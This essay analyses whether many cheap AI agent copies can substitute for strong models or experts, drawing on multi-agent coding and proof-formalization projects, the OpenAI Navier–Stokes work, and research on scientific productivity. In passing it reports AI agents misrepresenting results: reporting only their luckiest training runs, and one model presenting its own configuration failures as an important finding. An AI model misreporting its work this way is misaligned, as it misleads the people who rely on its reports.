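Cursor responded by separating the roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can appoint other planners for particular areas. Workers each complete one task and don't coordinate with other workers. A judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined the agents' work, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

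Under this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in nearly a week. The amount of code is a poor measure of success, and Cursor later acknowledged that the browser was far from polished.

### Mixing strong planners with cheap workers

Planning and carrying out a plan may require different levels of skill. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a later experiment in which Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet. Cursor scored their work on millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about this test.

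In two of the four configurations, one model did everything. In the other two, a stronger model planned and Composer 2.5, a fast and inexpensive one, did the work. After four hours, the four versions answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and all of them eventually reached 100%. The costs of the cheapest and the most expensive were:

| Planner | Workers | Cost of planning | Cost of the workers | Total |
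|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

The workers produced most of the text in every configuration, so replacing them with a cheaper model saved far more than replacing the planner could have. A more advanced planner didn't necessarily save more. Planning with Claude Fable 5 cost slightly less than planning with Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token. But Fable 5's workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more.

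This is the best evidence among these projects that many weaker agents can do work that would otherwise need strong ones. The setup resembles Brooks's surgical team, with the planner as surgeon. But the experiment didn't test Composer as its own planner, so it can't show how much the result depended on a strong planner. The models had probably also seen SQLite's code in training, since it is public. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Composer is its own model.

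The savings may disappear on smaller jobs. The unofficial guide claudefa.st describes tests on difficult web-research problems that each required reading about 31 million tokens. Fable 5 directing cheaper Sonnet 5 workers achieved 96% of the score at 46% of the cost of using one model throughout. The guide reports the opposite result on smaller tasks. A planner has to explain each task and read the results, which can take more work than doing a short task itself.

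The SQLite experiment also compared Cursor's new system for organising agents with its old one, using the same models and the same amount of time. With Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the rate of the new one. Most of this activity was wasted. The agents' changes conflicted more than 70,000 times, and 1,173 agents edited the most disputed file. Cursor had to pause the run. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80%.

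Problems often arose because two planners, unaware of each other, designed the same component in different ways. The old system, for example, produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. In the new system, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles any contradictions. Workers were bad at resolving conflicts with one another's code, so Cursor gave that job to a neutral agent too.

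These changes also made the programs much shorter. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed the whole test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908. A client who looked only at the test score would have missed this difference, even though the longer program would probably be harder to maintain.

Cursor also added several reviewers that saw different information or used different models, because no single kind of review caught everything. Lin suspects this contributed a lot to the quality of the results. That fits the earlier findings on correlated mistakes, but Cursor doesn't report a run without the reviewers.

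### Following a known proof

The other three projects translated existing mathematical proofs into the language of the proof checker Lean, a process called formalization. Formalizing a proof takes much longer than reading it, because Lean needs even the obvious steps that mathematicians leave out, but the main ideas already exist.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of Claude formalized a simplified version of Wiles's proof in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. The copies wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

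The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could see which statements were ready to prove, and each statement had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same file. The failed attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate code.

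People occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents checked one another. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually examined whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, for instance, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent confirmed it and abandoned its planned proof. A proof checker can't do this, because it rejects a bad proof without showing whether the statement is worth attempting.

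*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second formalization with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents used ordinary programming tools, with no special mathematics platform and no guidance from a researcher during the run. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and each had its own virtual machine. In earlier trials on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of capacity.

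The second run took about a ninth as long as the first, but the larger team was not the only reason. The agents also wrote a third as many tokens. Although the team was at least ten times as large, it wrote only about three times as fast, at roughly 19,000 tokens a second compared with 6,300. The average agent wrote about 19 tokens a second, so many helpers probably spent much of their time waiting for a proof check or another agent's result.

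The agents also used a newer model, and Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions those milestones needed and 47 results from the first formalization. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning such a project, and the agents didn't have to do it.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much longer proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

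Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial plan with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of the agents, but the project clearly had expert guidance.

The known proof also had errors. Most were minor, but 34 needed substantial attention, and the most serious affected a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the agents found this gap by checking line by line, and that a claim in a 1986 paper had a counterexample. To get around the gap, however, Axiom worked with two specialists in the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem based on a theory that Solomon had published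 in 1976.

An earlier project had made slower progress on the same classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes an AI system from Tsinghua University that formalized four of the classification's theorems between January and August 2026. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time. One of the theorems depended on a network of 30,298 statements, and the longest chain that had to be formalized in order contained 458. If every statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could be at most 66 times as fast as one (30,298/458). The actual gain was much smaller, presumably because statements differ in difficulty and agents share limited resources. The system also made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project.

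### Whether numbers replaced skill

These projects are better evidence that agents can divide work than that they can make up for a lack of skill. Most used the strongest models available at the time, or models close to them. A single copy could already write good code or prove a small theorem, and the main problem was that the whole job was too large for one copy. None of the five tested whether many copies of an agent clearly worse than a specialist at the individual parts could complete such a job.

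Most of the teams also had something reliable to follow. The compiler had test suites and GCC, the SQLite project had a detailed manual, and the formalizations had published proofs and a nearly perfect verifier. Lin describes no comparable test for the browser, which was the least finished result, but one case isn't enough to establish the reason. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, welcomed the result but said it reveals nothing about mathematics itself. OpenAI claims that a team of 10,000 agents solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper when TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) appeared.

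Earlier models did much worse on the same jobs. Carlini gave the compiler project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 was the first to produce one that could build Linux. In Cursor's projects, GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long tasks much better than other models, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was also a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for programming.

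Those comparisons suggest that a better model helped more than a larger team would have. But Carlini doesn't report giving the weaker models more copies or a larger budget, so 160 copies of Opus 4.5 might have got further than 16. The compiler's history makes this doubtful. All 16 copies of Opus 4.6 got stuck on the same bug, and more copies would have got stuck on it too. The team advanced only after a person found a new way to divide the problem.

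Organisation sometimes mattered as much as the model. The same models that produced 70,000 conflicts in Cursor's old system built a working database in the new one, and Claude's agents completed the Fermat proof only after they had a map of the remaining work. A poorly organised team's failure is therefore weak evidence that its agents lack the necessary skill.

An operator who wants to know whether cheap copies can replace a strong model should run the comparison that Cursor left out. They could do a small part of the job once with the cheap model in every role, once with a strong planner and cheap workers, and once with the strong model throughout. If only the first run fails, the job still needs a strong planner. If the second also fails, the individual tasks are probably too hard for the cheap copies, or the planner hasn't divided the work finely enough.

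## Recognising tasks that turn on a single idea

The SQLite project broke down into pieces that cheap workers could build. Some jobs include a piece that nobody can divide, because it consists of having one idea. For example, a tax lawyer might see that an exemption written for farm machinery also covers a client's delivery robots, and the rest of the work is then routine. Anyone who gives such a job to many copies of a cheap agent has to judge whether any of them will ever have the idea.

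### Rare ideas and ideas out of reach

An agent may be able to find an idea but rarely do so. Suppose the exemption is in a public tax code that the agent can search, and one copy in 500 thinks to look under farm machinery. With about 1,150 copies, there is a 90% chance that at least one will find it.

Other ideas are out of reach for every copy. Suppose the lawyer thought of the exemption only because of a conversation with the official who drafted it and an old dispute over what counts as a machine. If the idea needs both, and no document the copies can open mentions either, every copy will fail at this step and running more of them won't help.

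Sometimes the copies have all the necessary facts between them, but no single copy has them all. One copy reads the exemption and another reads the engineers' description of the robots. The copy with the exemption has no reason to mention it, because it hasn't read the description of the robots. Giving both documents to one copy solves the problem, but the operator first has to suspect that they are related. Otherwise, with 1,000 documents, there are 499,500 pairs to try, which thousands of cheap copies could work through. If the idea needs three documents together, there are 166 million combinations.

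A language model has an advantage here because it has learned from far more fields than any specialist, so it may contain two facts that no one person knows together. But all its copies contain the same facts, so none of them can produce an idea that depends on a missing one until the operator supplies a document, a tool or a better model.

### Signs to look for before adding copies

If even one attempt in a trial succeeds, the model can find the idea. If none succeeds, the failed attempts may still contain parts of the answer. Suppose a solution needs three insights, and an expert who knows the solution finds the first insight in 20 of 100 failed attempts, the second in 15 and the third in 10. If the insights occur independently, about 0.3% of attempts will contain all three, and 770 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one that does. If none of the 100 contains the third insight,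 more attempts are unlikely to succeed. For a problem that nobody has solved, the operator can run this test on a similar problem whose solution appeared after the model was trained.

Testing the agent on easier versions of the problem can also help show whether it depends on a single idea. An agent that solves three increasingly hard versions in 50%, 10% and 2% of its attempts might solve the next in about 0.4%, so about 575 attempts would give it a 90% chance of solving that version at least once. If it instead solves the first two versions in 50% and 45% of its attempts but fails all 300 attempts at the third, the third probably needs something the agent lacks.

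The operator can also count how many different approaches the copies propose, and estimate the chance that the next copy will propose a new one. That chance is roughly the share of attempts so far whose approach has appeared only once, an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 100 copies propose 12 approaches, and two of those appear only once, the 101st copy has about a 2% chance of proposing a thirteenth.

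To test whether the copies would recognise a good idea, the operator can mix an expert's proposal with nine of the agent's own and ask fresh copies to pick the best. If they choose the expert's about one time in ten, they are guessing, and the job needs another judge. The operator can also tell the agent the idea and see whether it finishes the job. If it still fails, it lacks something besides the idea.

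### Whether ordinary researchers advance science

Scholars have long argued about a human version of this question. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". Sociologists later used the term "Ortega hypothesis" for the claim that great discoveries depend on small contributions from thousands of ordinary researchers.

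In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether important discoveries in physics depend on many minor contributions by checking whether the papers that announce them cite many little-known physicists. Those papers mostly cited a small elite, and so did papers of minor importance. The Coles concluded that few physicists contribute to progress through their research, and that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

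Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected that citations are a poor record of influence. They examined 15 papers on the history of genetics and found that the reference lists covered only about 30% of the earlier work that had visibly influenced the text. If authors omit obscure sources more often than famous ones, citation counts overstate the elite's share of influence.

Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin argued in 1976 that the Coles had neglected luck. Chance may decide which of many competent researchers makes a discovery. If so, the discoverers would still be few and famous afterwards, but having fewer researchers would lead to fewer discoveries.

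In 2010, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues ran a much larger citation study, covering the life, health, physical and social sciences. Highly cited papers relied more on other highly cited papers than less cited papers did. The study confirms the Coles' pattern but resolves neither objection, because it also uses citations and can't separate talent from luck.

Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. In their model, a paper's impact is a personal factor, which stays roughly constant through a career, multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. A scientist with half the personal factor needs twice the luck to write an equally influential paper. Adding copies of an agent doesn't raise the personal factor, but it gives more chances at luck, which can make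 up the difference if very lucky papers are common enough.

### Fields that lose a star

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to co-authors when 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place. This suggests the co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than a helpful colleague.

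A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), looked at fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Collaborators published less in the star's field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more there. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive.

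Both results are consistent with individual scientists having ideas that their colleagues can't easily replace but the field as a whole can. However, the replacements came from people with different knowledge, and the study doesn't show that these people were ordinary researchers. A team of copies has no such outsiders unless its operator adds other models or gives some copies different literature to read.

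### The Polymath projects

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. Participants in the first Polymath project looked for a new, elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in high-dimensional grids. Gowers asked people to post small thoughts immediately instead of working them out alone. After 37 days and about 800 substantive comments by 27 people, he announced that the problem was probably solved.

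In *The Polymath Project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the project's comments. A few participants wrote most of the material, but almost everyone contributed something that strongly influenced the work. Leadership also mattered a great deal. Gowers and another very active participant, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The project is good evidence that people outside the core can supply useful pieces, but it doesn't show that a group could manage without the core.

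In later work on the gaps between prime numbers, a group was very good at improving an existing idea, but the two largest advances came from individuals. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Tao organised a Polymath project that improved Zhang's method step by step and lowered the limit to 4,680. James Maynard, who had recently finished a doctorate, then found a different method that gave 600, and Tao independently found much the same method. A second Polymath round applied the group's techniques to the new method and lowered the limit to 246.

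In 2010, a Polymath group worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, the question of whether every infinite sequence of plus and minus ones must contain large imbalances. The group reduced the problem to a simpler case and then got stuck. In 2015, a reader's comment on Terence Tao's blog suggested a link with research Tao was doing at the time, and Tao solved the problem using the group's reduction and new work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. More participants in 2010 would probably not have helped, because the technique that completed the proof didn't exist yet.

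### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it.

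OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group. The Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements, two that the motion always stays smooth and two that it can break down, so OpenAI gave the two possibilities to separate groups.

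One of the problems OpenAI considered easier concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

People continued to steer the work by encouraging the groups to try different approaches, then using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that found the proof had received such insights and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and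 check it.

The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*) estimated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

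### Where the idea came from

The agents started from a human idea. Most specialists had been searching for a breakdown with computer simulations. Scientific American explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, instead looked at the outside force, a part of the equations that most experts left out. They built a solution from an infinite series of layers, each harmless by itself, that together made the fluid's speed infinite. But adding up the layers produced a force that wasn't smooth, so their result didn't meet the prize's conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work and that the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

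Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the same approach for most of a year, with publicly available models from both companies. Progress was slow until August, when they proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force. Their success led to the rumour that reached OpenAI. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone else to find it. Such a rumour suggests that the idea is within reach and that more attempts are worth paying for, even though it doesn't supply the idea.

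It is still unclear whether OpenAI received more than a rumour. Buckmaster questioned whether private material from the pair's Codex sessions had played a role. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI said it didn't look at their data but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.

The Euler result probably contributed more to the final proof than its small share of the effort suggests. It took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 × 50), while 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000. An intermediate result can turn one nearly impossible step into two difficult ones, and solving those in order, with a test after each, takes far fewer attempts than solving both at once. This works only if someone can tell that the intermediate result is correct and relevant, as OpenAI's staff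 did here.

It is hard to say how much the 10,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents or with an older model. Running many agents had some clear uses, such as covering both possible answers and several approaches at once. But OpenAI started the project because the new model was so much better than the last one, and it switched to a still better version before the proof was finished. Buckmaster and Alpöge's slow progress during a year with weaker models also suggests that model quality mattered, although two people with AI assistants can't make nearly as many attempts as 10,000 agents.

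### Three hours per problem

A month later, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

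On average, each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, which rules out thousands of agents per problem.

| | Navier–Stokes, September | Mathematics release, October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | The open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results | Navier–Stokes and Euler | 372 |
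| Output tokens per result | About 130 billion for Navier–Stokes | Roughly 1 to 20 million |
| Cost per result | Several million dollars | Roughly $100 to $1,000, without the failures |

The average agent in the Navier–Stokes group wrote about 13 million tokens, which is within the range for one October result. If each of the 4,000 problems took 20 million tokens, the total would be 80 billion, less than the Navier–Stokes proof took.

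Including failures raises the October costs. OpenAI obtained results on about 9% of the problems, so if a failure took as much computing as a success, each result took about 32 hours of computing and cost $1,100 to $11,000. Those figures are still tiny compared with the ones for Navier–Stokes.

In October, OpenAI spread its computing over thousands of problems instead of concentrating it on one, so each solution added to the total. With a model good enough to solve some open problems in a few hours, an operator can find out which ones are solvable by trying them all. This suits a client who would be happy with any 372 new theorems, but one who needs a particular theorem would have had about a one-in-eleven chance of getting a result, assuming the problem was typical of the list.

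Three hours wasn't enough for every result in OpenAI's release. One exception was the first proof that a whole strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more computing. They also note that the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Having both methods in one model helps with that kind of idea, which a group of specialists who each knew one of them could easily miss.

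Together, the two cases suggest that the model determines which ideas an agent can find, and that running many agents helps mainly with the hardest of these. Neither case involved mediocre agents. The best evidence on weaker agents is still the test on Erdős problems, in which two cheaper models, despite repeated attempts, solved none of the nine that a stronger model had solved.

### When agents have to choose what to study

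Mathematics has a nearly perfect way to recognise a good proof. In most research, the agent also has to decide which ideas are worth testing properly and when the evidence is good enough.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One asked how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

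The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones, so a shortage of initial ideas wasn't the main problem. The agents gave up on these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

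Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. An operator could assign each hypothesis to a different copy and forbid it to give up before a proper test, but someone would have to know what a proper test is. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

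*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clearer target. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Using many copies carries the same risk when the measure is noisy. Suppose 20 copies each test a worthless change, and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above average by chance, and the best of a larger team will score even higher. Repeating the winning run with fresh data usually exposes the error.

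Epoch also told Fable 5 the idea by giving it the text of the published paper, but the agent still didn't match the paper's result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short, though they had probably seen the paper in training. The models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it, so more copies searching for it would not have been enough.

### Whether teams have better ideas

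In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five cheap follow-up experiments for each paper. Each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. Separate agents then ran the experiments, including those the proposers had ranked last, and three AI judges assessed the experiments.

Teams averaged 2.67 sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, compared with 2.00 for single agents, but the difference was too uncertain to show that teams were better overall. Teams cost $23.90 per paper, and single agents cost $15.30. The agents often had the same ideas. On one paper, the four stronger models all began with the same check, both alone and as teams. Of all the proposed experiments, 44% were on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written after reading only the paper.

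Teams made up of copies of a small model, GPT-6 Luna, produced routine experiments cheaply but were an expensive way to get original ones. Working as a team raised Luna's average from 0.71 good experiments per paper to 2.00, at about $8 per paper. For $100, Luna's teams produced 25 good experiments, compared with 15 from GPT-6 Astra working alone. But they proposed only seven experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, for a total of $57, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone proposed 20 for $70. These figures are rough because they come from only seven papers and rely on AI judges.

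The agents also had trouble recognising their best ideas. The experiment they ranked first was the judges' favourite more often than a random choice would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the first one they wrote. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding.

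In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found similar weaknesses in newer models. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. If an operator asks such a model to choose among ideas from its copies and an expert, it may therefore reject the expert's idea even when that idea is better.

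It may be better to have a person choose. At five minutes per one-page proposal, an expert can read 100 in just over eight hours, or less if a cheap model groups the duplicates first. This is practical when the expert can recognise a good idea from its description. If finding the good idea requires running a full experiment on each one, the cost of those experiments limits how many copies are worth having.

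## Working out how many copies replace one expert

The number of copies worth running depends on the cost of testing each idea, each attempt's chance of success, the verifier's false positive rate, how often copies fail together, and the hours of human work that remain. A small trial can supply many of these numbers. In a few fields, researchers have already measured how far extra computation makes up for a weaker system, or how much faster work goes when more people join.

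### Trading training for search

The clearest estimate comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. During a game, the program searches possible continuations and the network evaluates the positions it reaches. Jones varied the amount of training and, on a nine-by-nine board, also varied the size of the search before each move, from one position to 512.

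A network with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well. If a well-trained network examines ten positions per move, a network of the same size with a tenth of the training needs to examine about 150. One with a hundredth of the training would need about 2,250, which is beyond the range Jones tested. Each network's strength also levelled off as its search grew.

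Jones expected search to need much less compute than training to improve play, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. By the same reasoning, extra attempts suit a client with one hard job better than a client with thousands of jobs, who would benefit more from a better model.

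In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. It would win equally often if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. A strong Hex player may therefore be one that has sampled more strategies. If so, adding copies would directly substitute for skill. Jones says the matching win rates may be a coincidence.

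Later work supports the regularity of these curves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to Jones's data and accurately predicted the effect of larger searches from smaller ones. Neither result gives a rate for office work. The rules of Hex determine who has won, and each step of a search builds on earlier ones, whereas separate copies can't see one another's work. Brown and colleagues found that, with language models, the better use of computation varies by task.

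### How much parallel research overlaps

Growth economists use a rougher exchange rate for people. In their models, the speed of progress in a field is proportional to

N<sup>λ</sup>

where N is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their work adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. A lower λ means that people partly repeat one another's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

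| λ | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.9 times | 14 million times as many |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 316 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 times as many |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |

Published values cover most of this table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a review of earlier estimates in which Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs. The estimates depend partly on how a study measures inputs, such as in dollars or full-time staff, and outputs, such as in patents.

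*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates for three areas of AI research and gets 1.40, which is higher than any figure in the table. At that value, doubling the researchers would more than double the speed, which is hard to believe of copies that share their mistakes. The underlying study, by Ho and Whitfill, measured labour by the number of published authors. Computing power was also growing quickly over the same period, so some of the measured effect may be due to hardware. The study's own estimates are also very uncertain. For one of the three areas, the 90% interval for the overall return to research effort runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and progress would accelerate itself only if the return were above 1.

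A power law also leaves out any limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers who want to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell proposes that a field can use only a limited amount of parallel effort at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and recombining work raise this limit. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

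An operator can run a small version of that experiment. If four copies make twice as much progress as one in a day, and 16 make four times as much, λ is about 0.5 over that range. If an expert works five times as fast as one copy, matching the expert's speed takes 25 copies at that λ, compared with about nine if λ is 0.75 and 56 if it is 0.4. This calculation covers only speed and assumes that a copy, given enough time, would finish the job to the expert's standard.

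### The case for and against a vast AI workforce

People who expect a lot from parallel AI labour start with how much of it there could be. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day's human work. At the speed of human thought, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would give OpenAI 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of software tasks, which would give 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Chan and colleagues use a similar method and get 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

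With that much labour, a client can be selective. Copies may be cheap enough that it makes sense to have ten of them study a project for a month and then throw away nine of their drafts, which nobody would pay ten junior programmers to do. This is an advantage over a human team if the client can tell which draft to keep.

Doubters point out that some inputs, such as time and variety, don't increase with the number of copies. Trammell notes that many experiments consist of computations that have to happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't speed up any of them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. On variety, Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make teams of AI agents more varied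 than human ones.

Judgement may be even scarcer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that a shortage of people could hold back AI research if agents lack "taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, and that a shortage of computing power for those experiments could also hold it back. Forecasts are very sensitive to how quickly taste improves. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, put an estimate of faster improvement into an existing forecasting model. The share of simulations in which better taste alone made AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%.

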